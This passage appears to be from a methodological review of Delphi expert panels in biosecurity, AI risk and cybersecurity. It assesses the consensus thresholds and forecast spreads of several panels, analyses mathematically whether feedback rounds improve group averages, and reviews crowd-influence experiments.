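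All twelve experts rated their own knowledge of biosecurity as moderate to high, but only seven did so for weapons based on synthetic biology. Because the study focused on biosecurity, the researchers chose not to recruit specialists in the other technologies it covered, such as AI. Yet when asked which of these technologies mattered most, the panel put AI tools for designing proteins near the top. The experts may be right, but those who agreed on this mostly work in other fields.

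Sabra and colleagues based a questionnaire with 131 items on the interviews. They dropped questions on which the experts agreed in the first round, but the second round still had 121 items. They required 80 per cent agreement on yes-or-no questions and 75 per cent on rating scales. Results below these thresholds could still count as "tendential consensus", which was strong if at least 75 per cent of the answers fell on two adjacent points of the scale and weak if they fell on three.

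The weak version is poor evidence of agreement, because most of the scales had five points and three adjacent points cover more than half the scale. If twelve people each picked a point at random, at least nine of them would land within three adjacent points about 54 per cent of the time. At least nine would land within two adjacent points only about 6 per cent of the time, so a strong tendential consensus is some evidence of agreement, at least on a single item. Three questions used three-point scales, on which any set of answers would meet the weak version.

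The experts agreed most clearly about shortcomings. They reached consensus that experts are not aware enough of biological weapons, that regulation will not keep pace with synthetic biology, and that governance cannot adapt quickly enough. They also agreed that biosafety legislation was sufficient as of 2024, which suggests they worried more about the speed of change than about present gaps.

The panel agreed less about remedies. It ranked raising awareness, together with education and training, as the most effective way to improve global biosecurity, but with only strong tendential consensus. It reached no consensus on how to raise awareness. Incentives, the most popular suggestion, reached only weak tendential consensus. The panel did reach full consensus on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. As in the 2017 study of defensive research, the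 panel agreed more easily on a general aim than on how to achieve it.

The study emphasizes engineered weapons, but when its experts ranked biological threats by level of concern, naturally occurring pathogens came first with 54 points and the deliberate release of a genetically modified pathogen came last with 31. Although someone can consider a threat minor today and still want governments to prepare for it, this ranking doesn't support giving engineered weapons priority over natural outbreaks.

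Eleven of the twelve experts also expected synthetic agents to become more relevant than conventional ones within 50 years, and eight of those eleven thought this possible within ten years. Sabra and colleagues report the second figure as 73 per cent, which is a share of the eleven, but it is 67 per cent of the whole panel.

The last stage was a video workshop in August 2024, where the experts could see who held which view, unlike in the anonymous survey. Sabra and colleagues used it partly to check for false consensus, by returning to some of the questions with clear dissent. The experts sketched policy recommendations together, and the researchers later wrote them up from the notes. The survey percentages therefore measure support for the questionnaire's items, not for the wording of the recommendations.

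Secrecy limits what outsiders can check in this study too. Participants in an earlier workshop had discussed imagined attacks with bacteria, engineered yeast and bioregulators (substances that act on the body's own control systems), and the panel then helped devise another imagined attack, with a virus. The researchers are withholding the results because they could help an attacker. Readers cannot judge how far these scenarios influenced the survey answers, and no second panel answered the survey without discussing them first.

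### What 272 experts on AI agreed about

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger study, run in late 2025. Over three rounds, 272 international experts rated 24 risks from AI and gave their reasons. Several of the risks were matters of national security, such as weapons and cyberattacks. For each risk within their expertise, the experts estimated how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years, once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

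The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. For these ratings, Saeri and colleagues set a demanding rule for consensus, which required 90 per cent of the answers to lie within one point of the median. By this rule, the experts agreed that AI users and affected members of the public are highly vulnerable to most risks, and that the developers of general-purpose AI are highly responsible for dealing with most risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similarly high ratings for responsibility.

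Agreement was much rarer in the middle of the scale. The experts reached consensus in 81 per cent of cases where the median vulnerability was 5, but in only 14 per cent where it was 3. This was despite a rule that makes consensus easier at a median of 3, where answers of 2, 3 and 4 all count, than at a median of 5, where only 4 and 5 do. When a group with a median of 3 missed the threshold, more than a tenth of the experts must have chosen 1 or 5. Many of the "moderately vulnerable" ratings therefore come from divided groups, but a reader who saw only the medians would think the experts had broadly agreed on a moderate rating.

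The experts also agreed little about which risks deserve the most attention. When asked for the three that concerned them most, they chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, but only 26.8 per cent did so. Picking three of the 24 risks at random would have put each risk on 12.5 per cent of the lists. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth by rated severity. The experts could name any risk as a top concern but rated severity only in their own areas, which may explain part of the difference.

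Their estimates of catastrophe were high. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or damage to institutions on the scale of a civilisation. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability by late 2030 was at least 10 per cent if everyone carries on as usual. Even with pragmatic efforts, it stayed above 5 per cent for all 24. Three risks stood near the top of both the severity ratings and the list of concerns:

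| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic efforts | Experts naming it a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |

The intervals show how uncertain the average is, and individual answers vary far more. If 50 experts rated weapons and cyberattacks, for example, an interval of 15.1 to 27.5 per cent would imply a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, slightly more than the average. Since nobody can answer below zero, a spread that wide would mean that many experts gave low figures while a minority gave very high ones. Few would have answered close to the average of 21 per cent.

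Part of this spread may come from experts interpreting the questions differently. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some may have thought mainly of financial losses, which are easier to quantify, and others of deaths or the collapse of democratic institutions. The thresholds may not be equivalent either, since losses of 100 billion dollars are much more common than events that kill a million people. The researchers also left "pragmatic" efforts undefined because they feared that a specific budget would anchor the answers, so each expert imagined a different set of policies.

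The researchers found the results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. That is a wide margin, since an estimate of 20 per cent could then fit a true figure of 2 per cent. Forecasting tournaments had produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but at least one of them defined a catastrophe as 800 million or more deaths. These comparisons cannot settle whether the panel was too pessimistic.

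Events will test Saeri's panel better than they tested the earlier ones, because its experts made many forecasts with the same deadline. Their average probabilities can be added even when the events are linked. The sums imply that, on average, at least 2.5 of the 24 risks will have led to a catastrophe by late 2030 under business as usual, or at least 1.5 with pragmatic efforts. If 2030 ends without any such catastrophe, that will count against the panel, but less than 24 separate misses would, because one disaster, or its absence, could count under several headings.

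The article does not compare the results of the three rounds, so it cannot show whether the discussion changed the averages or only narrowed the spread. But Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can compare the first-round averages with the final ones now, and compare both with what has happened once 2030 ends.

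## What has agreement among cybersecurity experts shown?

Ordinary cyberattacks happen every day, whereas catastrophic biological attacks are too rare to test a panel's forecasts. Incident records or experiments could therefore check much of what cybersecurity panels conclude. Researchers have rarely done so, and most of these studies show only what a group of specialists agreed on. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a review of 151 works, argues that a Delphi study can support a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger".

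Whether that is a serious limitation depends on the question. When a panel chooses what to teach or what to print on a label, agreement is what the researchers wanted. But when a panel explains why an attack succeeded or predicts which risks will grow, there is a right answer, and the whole panel can get it wrong.

### Choosing what to teach

In *Identifying Core Concepts of Cybersecurity* (2017), Parekh, DeLatte and colleagues describe two panels they ran at the same time in 2014. One chose concepts for any first course in cybersecurity, and the other chose concepts that students should know when they graduate. The panels had 33 and 31 members, and 29 people sat on both. The experts first proposed topics, then rated each one from 1 to 10 for importance, difficulty and timelessness (how well it would outlast current technology). They rated the topics three times, and between rounds they saw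 the median and the middle half of the ratings.

By the last round, the middle half of the importance ratings spanned two points or less for 37 of the 38 first-course topics and 52 of the 53 graduate topics. Some of this convergence may have come from the procedure. Only experts who rated a topic outside the middle half had to justify it in writing, so busy panellists could save time by moving toward the group. The people answering also changed between rounds, with 15 to 22 members of each panel replying in any one round.

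The facilitators influenced the content too. The two panels' first lists were unexpectedly similar, so the facilitators restarted the first-course panel and asked for topics about adversarial thinking, which means reasoning about what attackers want and can do. Sherman, Oliva and colleagues (2017), in *Creating a Cybersecurity Concept Inventory*, list the five winners, all with a median importance of 9:

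- identifying vulnerabilities and failures
- identifying attacks on confidentiality, integrity, availability and authentication
- devising a defence
- identifying the security goals
- identifying potential targets and attackers

Parekh and colleagues took the results as confirmation that adversarial thinking is vital, but the first-course panel's instructions had already built that view into its list. The graduate panel is better evidence because it had no such instruction and its top topics still reflected adversarial thinking, though its top five also included privacy and ethics. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (Sherman, Herman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the project then based the tests for both groups of students on the first-course panel's five concepts.

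Teachers can still use the list as a common starting point, which was its purpose. But two of the three ratings, difficulty and timelessness, were about facts. Difficulty depends on how many students master a topic, which a test can measure. Parekh and colleagues trust the difficulty ratings less because experts often misjudge what students find hard. Timelessness is a forecast, and its ratings correlated with those for importance at 0.67 on one panel and 0.86 on the other, so the experts may not have judged it separately. The researchers also disagreed with some of the results. For example, the graduate panel rated homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it, as unimportant and very difficult, while the researchers expected it to become very important and not overly difficult.

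Panels have also set priorities for industry. For *Ask the Experts* (2020), researchers interviewed 22 privacy and security specialists and then surveyed them twice to decide what a security label on internet-connected devices should contain. The panel's choices show what specialists consider useful to buyers, but only a study of buyers could show whether they understand the label or choose safer devices because of it.

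### Recommending defences

People who recommend a defence usually expect it to work, so their recommendations reflect both priorities and predictions. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*, studied how organisations should express and judge confidence in the threat warnings they exchange. They drew up 21 practices from interviews and documents, then asked an online panel whether each was feasible, sustainable and important. The panellists voted anonymously but could talk to one another.

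Only four people took part, and one had to leave before the last round to deal with an emergency at work. All four endorsed four practices on every count:

- take a possibly hacked machine offline but leave it switched on for investigators
- check with system administrators before reporting a threat
- check the organisation's own monitoring console before reporting a threat
- act first on warnings from trusted organisations

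Kantor and colleagues call these practices "strongly recommended", although they describe their results as preliminary. Four people can easily all agree. If 60 per cent of all specialists considered each practice important, four picked at random would all say so 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴), so on average two or three of 21 practices would receive unanimous support. The panel also had no way to tell whether following these practices stops more attacks.

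In the last round, the three remaining panellists all supported the US Department of Homeland Security's standard language for stating confidence. Agreement is more useful here, because a shared vocabulary works only if people adopt it. The discussion also improved a proposal to give every report an expiry date of less than a year. Two of the three supported the expiry date, but all three backed a more flexible marker of how fresh the information is.

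Campbell (2018), in *Solutions for counteracting human deception in social engineering attacks*, asked 20 experts from a professional security association about attacks that trick people into giving access or information. Over three rounds, they agreed on three main problems and a set of countermeasures. Le praises the design but points out that the study shows only that practitioners agreed the countermeasures work. To test one, a company could apply it to a random half of its staff and compare how often each half falls for simulated attacks. The panel's agreement would be a sensible way to choose which countermeasures to test first.

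### Explaining attacks

In *A Delphi study to recognize and assess systems of systems vulnerabilities* (2022), Olivero, Bertolino and colleagues asked experts a factual question, whether combining independent systems creates weaknesses that no single system has. The researchers suspected that it does. A system of systems is a set of independent systems that work together, such as a clinic's patient records and the screens that manage its waiting room. Of the 37 people invited, 15 took part, and all 15 completed the three rounds, which lasted 157 days. Ten of them had less than three years' experience in security, privacy or trust, although most were experienced in related fields.

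The panel read short descriptions of three attacks based on real ones: a breach of the clinic's records, the takeover of a journalist's online accounts, and a flaw in radiation detectors at a nuclear plant. For each case, they answered 21 questions about the systems involved, what the attack affected, how someone could have detected the weakness, and what might prevent it.

Olivero and colleagues counted 60 per cent agreement as consensus. In the first round, 18 of the questions had yes-or-no answers, and with 15 panellists, any split except eight to seven met that threshold. Random answers would have produced consensus in about 61 per cent of these results. The actual figure was 80 per cent, which is better than chance but less impressive than it sounds.

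Olivero and colleagues reported that, across the three cases combined, the panel jointly rejected seven statements, accepted four, and disagreed or gave answers that varied by case on the other ten. Rejections may have outnumbered acceptances because many questions offered six possible answers, some of them implausible, and it is easier to rule out an implausible answer than to find the true cause. For example, the experts largely agreed that the attacks had not affected the reason the systems worked together.

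On the main question, whether the weakness arose from the combination of systems, the panel reached no consensus in any of the three cases. In the final round, 53 per cent disagreed in each case, while between 27 and 47 per cent agreed. Some experts blamed one faulty component, and others blamed the connections. Olivero and colleagues concluded that the field lacks a shared vocabulary and acknowledged that panellists had read the case descriptions differently. For a real attack, an engineer could repair one component and repeat the attack to see whether it still works, which would provide evidence that another round of questionnaires would not.

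Feedback did not bring the panel much closer together either. Counting each question separately for each case gives 63 results, of which 46 reached the threshold in the first round and 44 in the second. But the two rounds are hard to compare, because the researchers added "rarely" and "might be" as answers to the 18 yes-or-no questions after some panellists found the original options too crude.

The three questions with unchanged scales allow a fairer comparison. Of their nine medians across the three cases, five stayed the same after feedback and four moved by a point or less. Nobody changed an answer in the third round, so that round only confirmed that the panel's views were stable.

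### Predicting risks

Weir, Loureiro-Koechlin and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Factor*, asked how changes in computing might cause major incidents in the UK's critical infrastructure by 2040. They approached 40 people and recruited 22, of whom 17 were based in the UK. In the first round, they held open interviews and condensed about 200,000 words of transcript into a 2,000-word report of statements. In the second, the experts rated their agreement with each statement and ranked the most important risks and remedies.

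The researchers kept nine risks and eight remedies. To their surprise, the panel was most concerned about poor responses to accidents and attacks, caused by things like inadequate training or badly designed systems. The experts ranked most AI risks lower, and only AI-based phishing, which uses AI to write or personalise deceptive messages, made the final nine. They answered between January and June 2024, before a period of rapid progress in AI, so this part of the ranking may be the most outdated. Weir and colleagues also explain that the panel took existing work on AI risks for granted and concentrated on what that work might miss.

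The experts often agreed with the general idea of a statement rather than its prediction. One statement was that growing interconnection would let minor failures spread to vital services by 2040. Of the 20 experts who gave an opinion, 18 agreed at least somewhat. But in the comments, one doubted that the problem would be bigger in 2040, and others noted that it already exists or that better design can control it. The researchers then rewrote the statements in response to comments. Four panellists discussed the results with three government specialists at a workshop, but the panel did not rate the new wording.

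Weir and colleagues argue that leaving out a theme would not invalidate their forecasts because forecasts have "no ground truth", but that is true only until 2040. Events could by then disprove the panel's expectation that quantum computing would have no major impact. A prediction that minor failures "will sometimes" spread is much harder to disprove. The researchers could have made it testable by asking how many power cuts in 2040 will begin with a software failure in another sector.

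### Rating likelihood and impact

Many companies assess cyber risk by listing threats to a system, scoring each for likelihood and impact, and dealing with the highest-scoring threats first. Le describes this procedure for STRIDE, a widely used checklist of six kinds of threat, including tampering and information disclosure. Experts usually provide the scores, and methods such as CyberRiskDELPHI build a Delphi study into the assessment.

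In a typical design, panellists score every threat for likelihood and impact, perhaps from 1 to 5, and do so again after feedback. The final medians then go into a formula, most simply risk = likelihood × impact, or into a coloured grid.

The point at which the facilitator does the multiplication can change the result. Suppose five analysts score the threat of phishing emails:

| Analyst | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
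|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Multiplying the two medians gives 25, the highest possible risk, although four of the five analysts put it at 5. The median of their individual products is 5. A and B may be thinking of the many emails that staff delete, and C and D of the rare one that gives an attacker control of the network. If the facilitator circulates reasons as well as numbers, the panel can notice the difference and score the two events separately, which would improve on averaging. If the panellists see only medians, they may drift toward 5 and 5 and agree on a score that few of them would have given.

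A panel can also produce a coherent ranking without feedback. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), Miller, Appleby and colleagues asked 39 cybersecurity experts to assess the same realistic system independently. When the researchers combined the ratings of each attack's components, a coherent consensus emerged. A Delphi study therefore needs to produce more than a coherent ranking to justify its extra rounds.

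Le warns against letting the experts who supply a model's numbers also judge whether its results are right, because they would miss any mistakes they share. Defining the points on the rating scale as measurable rates would help. If a likelihood of 4 means "about once a year in a company of this size" rather than just "likely", incident records can show whether threats rated 4 happen that often.

### What the agreement supports

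| Study | Experts | Rounds | Were first-round and final answers compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parekh and colleagues | 33 and 31 | Topic lists, then three rounds of ratings | Yes, but the analysis covers only the spread |
| Kantor and colleagues | 4, then 3 | Three | No, the report gives one set of votes |
| Campbell | 20 | Three | Le's account mentions no comparison |
| Olivero and colleagues | 15 | Three | Yes, but the scale changed for 18 of 21 questions |
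| Weir and colleagues | 22 | Interviews, then one round of ratings | No, the first round had no ratings |

Only one of these five studies, by Olivero and colleagues, reports both the first-round and final answers to every question. None reports checking its answers against incident data, so their results cannot show whether the extra rounds made the experts more accurate.

This supports Le's warning against treating agreement as proof that a defence works. Le also writes that this is the most common mistake in papers using Delphi, but that is one reviewer's judgement, not a count. The studies here are mostly careful to avoid it. Parekh and colleagues warn against giving their ratings too much authority, and Olivero and colleagues emphasise how little their panel agreed on. Weir and colleagues are less careful when they conclude, without attributing the view to the panel, that increasing risks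 "will all contribute" to damaging failures.

Some studies don't support even a claim of consensus. Under Olivero's threshold, a nine-to-six vote counted as agreement, and Weir's panel never rated the final statements.

In another respect, Le's rule is too strict, because agreement that experts reach independently is some evidence that they are right. Its weight should depend on how often such experts have been right about similar questions. Some cybersecurity researchers measure this by giving experts test questions with known answers and weighting their estimates accordingly. A panel's good record on such questions can justify a cautious factual claim based on its estimates, whether or not its members agree.

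## Why might a second round improve the average?

A second round is worth the panellists' time only if feedback reduces errors that averaging leaves behind.

### Errors that averaging leaves behind

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity. Part of their error, the shared bias b, is the same for everyone. The rest varies from expert to expert with variance s², and the correlation r measures how far any two experts' individual errors go together. The expected squared error of their mean is

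b² + s²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

Two analysts' errors may correlate because they read the same intelligence reports or trained in the same place. If there is no correlation, the second term is s²/n, which shrinks toward zero as the panel grows. Otherwise it never falls below r × s². With s² = 1, the second term takes these values:

| Number of experts | Uncorrelated errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.3) |
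|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

With a correlation of 0.3, adding ninety experts to a panel of ten hardly improves the average, and no panel size reduces b². Becker (2018) points out in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that even an infinitely large group would not give a perfectly accurate answer.

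Dalkey found signs of shared bias in the 1968 student experiments at RAND. The typical error of a group's median was appreciably larger than expected from the scatter of the students' answers, assuming they scattered independently around the truth. In another experiment, graduate students forecast economic indicators, a subject they had much more information about. Their errors were only slightly larger than expected from the scatter, but there were too few forecasts to be sure of the pattern.

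A second round could therefore help if it brought out information that reduces the shared bias or gave better-informed experts more influence on the result, but not if it only made the experts agree more.

### How feedback moves the mean

Suppose the facilitator reports the mean x̄, and expert i, who first answered xᵢ, moves a fraction wᵢ of the way toward it. The second answer is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + wᵢ(x̄ − xᵢ)

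Averaging these second answers gives the new mean:

x̄′ = x̄ − cov(w, x)

The covariance, cov(w, x), is positive if experts with high estimates move a larger fraction of the way to the mean than those with low estimates, and negative if they move a smaller fraction. If everyone moves the same fraction, the covariance is zero and the mean does not change, because the high estimates fall by as much in total as the low ones rise.

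For example, five analysts estimate how many criminal groups use a certain kind of ransomware. The true number is 10, and their first answers are 4, 8, 10, 14 and 24.

| Who moves halfway to the mean | Second answers | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4, 8, 10, 14, 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Everyone | 8, 10, 11, 13, 18 | 10 | 12 |
| Only the analyst who said 24 | 4, 8, 10, 14, 18 | 14 | 10.8 |
| Only the analyst who said 4 | 8, 8, 10, 14, 24 | 16 | 12.8 |

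Feedback narrows the range in all three cases but improves the mean in only one. When everyone moves, agreement increases most but the mean does not change.

Experts who keep their first answers gain influence over the mean when others move towards it. In the ransomware example, each analyst's first answer has a weight of 20 per cent in the first mean. If only the analyst who said 24 moves halfway to the mean, that analyst's first answer has a weight of 12 per cent in the second mean and each of the others has 22 per cent. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, prove a general version of this result for any number of rounds and any pattern of who listens to whom. The shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations of the first answers, equals the inequality of influence (its standard deviation divided by its mean) multiplied by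 the correlation between influence and first answers. In the example, this is 0.2 × −0.88 = −0.18 standard deviations, which is the fall from 12 to 10.8.

The result changes slightly if the facilitator reports the median, as many do. If all five analysts move halfway toward the median of 10, they answer 7, 9, 10, 12 and 17. The mean improves from 12 to 11, but the first-round median of 10 was already a better answer. Dalkey noted that the median cannot change unless somebody crosses it. If the facilitator reports the mean instead and everyone moves halfway toward 12, the median rises from 10 to 11, away from the truth.

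Individual analysts benefit from feedback even when the panel's mean does not. Their average squared error equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance of their answers. When everyone moves halfway to the mean, the squared error of the mean stays at 4, but the variance falls from 46.4 to 11.6, so the average squared error falls from 50.4 to 15.6. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 cases from six published papers in which group members answered a question before and after learning one another's views. The spread of answers fell in 90 per cent of these cases. In most conditions, people who changed their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's mean got worse.

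A Delphi study will probably improve the advice that panellists later give separately to their own agencies. But a sponsor who uses only the panel's average may gain nothing, even if each panellist has learned a lot.

### Why better-informed experts might hold their ground

Dalkey explained the improvement in the RAND experiments by dividing each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate than those of the swingers or the group as a whole. When the swingers moved toward the group's average, the average moved toward the holdouts, and so usually toward the truth. In the ransomware example, the four analysts who did not say 24 have a mean of 9. If they keep their answers and the fifth comes down to 12, the panel's mean falls from 12 to 9.6, much closer to the true 10.

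But people may keep their answers for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The likelihood that a student would change an answer rose almost linearly with its distance from the median, up to about twice the distance between the median and the quartile on that side. Students near the median had little reason to move, whether or not they knew anything. If distance from the median fully explained who changed their answers, a second round would mostly move extreme answers closer to the median. A facilitator can limit the effect of extreme answers without a second round by taking the median of the first.

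Dalkey's data suggest that distance from the median was only part of the explanation. Among students whose answers were equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed more. Dalkey called this the "pull of the true" and found it much weaker than the pull of the median. Holdouts could not account for all the improvement either. Whole groups were more accurate than their holdouts on 94 questions in the first round and on 125 in the second. If the swingers had only converged on the average, holdouts who were more accurate than their group in the first round would have remained so in the second. Dalkey thought the students had useful information that they had not used in their first answers, but could not say how feedback brought it out.

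Students did not know the true answers, so something they did know must have affected how far they moved. A sensible person who is guessing gives way more readily than one who has good grounds for an answer. Pilgrim and Becker calculate how much weight an expert should put on their own first answer when revising, assuming that the expert's errors and the group's are independent:

weight on own answer = V / (V + v)

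If the error in the group's average has a variance of 0.25, an expert whose own error has a variance of 1 should move 80 per cent of the way to the average. A better-informed expert, whose error has a variance of 0.25, should move only half of the way. If everyone adjusted their ratings this way, the better-informed experts would automatically have more influence on the final average.

The best theoretical argument for a second round is that panellists can adjust the weights themselves by deciding how far to revise their ratings, while facilitators can rarely tell which experts deserve more weight. This depends on experts knowing how good their own answers are. Studies cited by Rowe and Wright found that self-rated expertise is a poor guide to accuracy, though deciding whether to keep one particular answer may be easier than rating one's expertise in general.

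A strong pull toward the median works against this mechanism. Pilgrim and Becker show that the average moves toward the truth only if people's influence is more strongly related to their accuracy than to how near they are to the average. They also found that giving accurate people too much influence can make the average less accurate by moving it past the truth. Even the most accurate member of a group may be less accurate than the group's average. Pilgrim and Becker could not test this part of their theory on the published experiments, because the data do not include how much influence each person had.

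Dalkey wanted to weaken the pull of the median by telling each panellist only where their answer ranked in the group, for example that it was higher than 80 per cent of the others. This would still give outliers a reason to think again, without giving them a number to copy. Dalkey also suggested skipping the second round on questions where the first-round median was probably accurate, because results on such questions got worse on average. This is partly arithmetic, since any change to a median that already equals the truth makes it less accurate.

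### Informational and normative influence

People change their answers after hearing from others for two main reasons, which Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished in 1955. Under informational influence, they treat other people's answers as evidence. Under normative influence, they go along with the group to fit in or avoid disapproval, sometimes without changing their private view. Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's conformity experiment with people who could see one another and with people who answered anonymously. According to Becker, people conformed in both conditions, but significantly less when anonymous.

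Anonymity should weaken normative influence in a Delphi study without removing it. A panellist who must write a justification for any answer outside the middle half of the ratings still has to do extra work to disagree. The pressure to conform also doesn't depend on who is right. A lone expert who knows about a classified incident and one who has misread the question may be equally far from the median and equally tempted to give in.

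Rowe and Wright found that reasons changed fewer forecasts than averages did, but changed them for the better. They concluded that informational influence is less compelling than normative influence but more effective. However, people who received no feedback also changed their forecasts more than those who read reasons, even though they had seen no answers to conform to. Some of the changes in all three groups may have been second thoughts, and reading reasons may have made people less likely to change an answer on a whim.

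An analyst who said 24 and learns that the panel's mean is 12 has good reason to reconsider, even without any wish to fit in. But if every analyst moves the same fraction of the way toward the mean, the mean stays at 12. This informational influence improves the average only if the analysts who are further from the truth move a larger fraction of the way.

Showing panellists the average adds no facts to those behind their first answers. If they only move part of the way toward it, the new mean is a reweighted version of the old one and stays within the range of the first answers. Suppose every analyst answered too low because they relied on an outdated police report. Moving toward the average cannot take them above the highest first answer, but a panellist who has since seen a newer report can lead them higher by writing down what it contains.

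### Experiments on crowds

Since 2011, several research teams have studied social influence using questions with known answers. Most participants were students or online volunteers, not experts, but the procedures are similar to Delphi with numerical feedback. Unlike many Delphi studies, these experiments also included control groups whose members answered repeatedly without learning what others thought.

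Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich and split them into groups of twelve. The students gave five successive estimates for each of six questions on Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country registered in 2006. Between estimates they saw the group's mean, everyone's answers, or nothing. The researchers paid only for accuracy, so the students gained nothing by conforming.

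Lorenz and colleagues found that feedback strongly reduced the spread of answers without significantly reducing the error of the group's average. Students who received feedback still became more confident in their answers than those who received none. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, which can happen even if the average stays the same. If the five ransomware analysts move halfway to the mean three times, their answers become 11, 11.5, 11.75, 12.25 and 13.5. The true figure of 10, which was the middle answer at the start, is now below all of them. An official who took the final range as a measure of uncertainty would exclude the right answer.

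Dalkey had seen something similar at RAND. For the same spread of answers, the average error was larger in the second round than in the first, so a narrow spread was a less reliable sign of accuracy after feedback.

The choice of average affected the Zurich results because a few students gave enormous estimates, which distorted the arithmetic mean. On the murder question, where the correct answer was 198, the arithmetic mean of the first answers was 838, while the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) was 174 and the median 170. Lorenz and colleagues judged accuracy by the geometric mean but showed students the arithmetic mean. The group's error fell slightly, which they attribute to students starting too low and moving up toward a mean that was too high. That improvement depended on the two errors being in opposite directions, so it might not occur with other questions. Some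 students also entered huge numbers for fun to see how far the mean would move, which would have had little effect on a median.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, obtained a more favourable result. They put online volunteers into groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. In 13 groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, and each person's answer was shown to the same number of people. In another 13 groups, 39 members saw only the answer of one central person. Eight control groups saw no one else's answers. Everyone answered three times.

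In the groups with equal connections, the average error of the mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and the error fell in 12 of the 13 groups. It hardly changed in the control groups (0.69 to 0.68), so thinking again was not enough to improve the mean. The error fell by about 11 per cent in the connected groups, while the spread of answers fell by 43 per cent, from 0.96 to 0.55.

The researchers found that, as the covariance formula requires, people who were further from the truth changed their answers more than others at the same distance from their neighbours' average (correlation 0.25). People's errors on one question were almost uncorrelated with their errors on another (0.04 and 0.03), so those who changed more were not simply poor estimators, and weighting people by past performance would probably not have produced the same gain. The volunteers seem to have had some sense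 of which of their own answers to trust.

In the groups with a central person, influence did not depend on knowledge. When that person's first answer was on the same side of the mean as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01.

A larger experiment with preregistered hypotheses did not reproduce the overall gain. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, put 4,000 people into groups of 20, and each group answered one question. Half of the groups exchanged only numbers over five rounds, and the other half talked in a chat room for three minutes. Exchanging numbers improved the mean in 45 of 100 trials, compared with 61 per cent in their reanalysis of three older experiments. If the trials were independent, the 95 per cent interval around the new result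 would run from about 35 to 55 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected by chance but not the older figure.

The experiment gave more support to the proposed mechanism. Groups that exchanged numbers improved when the less accurate members revised more, and got worse when the more accurate members did. But the results cast doubt on whether less accurate people can be relied on to revise more. The researchers suggest that some of their questions may have weakened the usual link between confidence and accuracy, but they do not claim to know.

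The chat groups improved in 54 per cent of trials. They improved in 69 per cent when most members' first answers were on the same side of the mean as the truth, but in only 40 per cent when most were on the other side. The most talkative person strongly influenced the outcome, though talkative people were no more accurate than others. Delphi variants that add a discussion between rounds therefore risk giving influence to whoever talks most, although a facilitator can restrain that person, unlike in an open chat room.

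Skewed answers complicate the comparison further. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with unequal influence among members when a few answers were far higher than the rest, and with equal influence when answers followed a bell curve. This is because a few wild guesses can dominate the mean. A person with extra influence is unlikely to be one of the few wild guessers, so they will usually pull the group back toward ordinary answers. Security estimates are often skewed in this way, as in the RAND panel's first round, where answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. The median or geometric mean deals with wild guesses more directly and needs no second round.

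Two experiments with clinicians come closer to an expert panel. In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, clinicians who made less accurate diagnostic assessments revised them more after seeing their peers' answers, and the network's assessments improved. *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* reports the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.66 between inaccuracy and revision. The correlation among the online volunteers was 0.25, but that experiment used a different task and may have measured the link differently.

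Clinicians may know when to trust their judgement because they often find out whether a diagnosis was right. Malware analysts may get similar practice from identifying many malicious programs. Specialists in biological attacks or nuclear terrorism have had very few outcomes to learn from, so their reluctance to change an answer is weaker evidence that the answer is good.

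## Did extra rounds beat the first-round average in controlled experiments?

Extra rounds usually beat the first-round average, but the gains were small, and most of the panellists were students answering questions outside any field of expertise. Researchers have run such experiments since the 1960s and still disagree about how far the results apply to panels of experts.

### The RAND experiments

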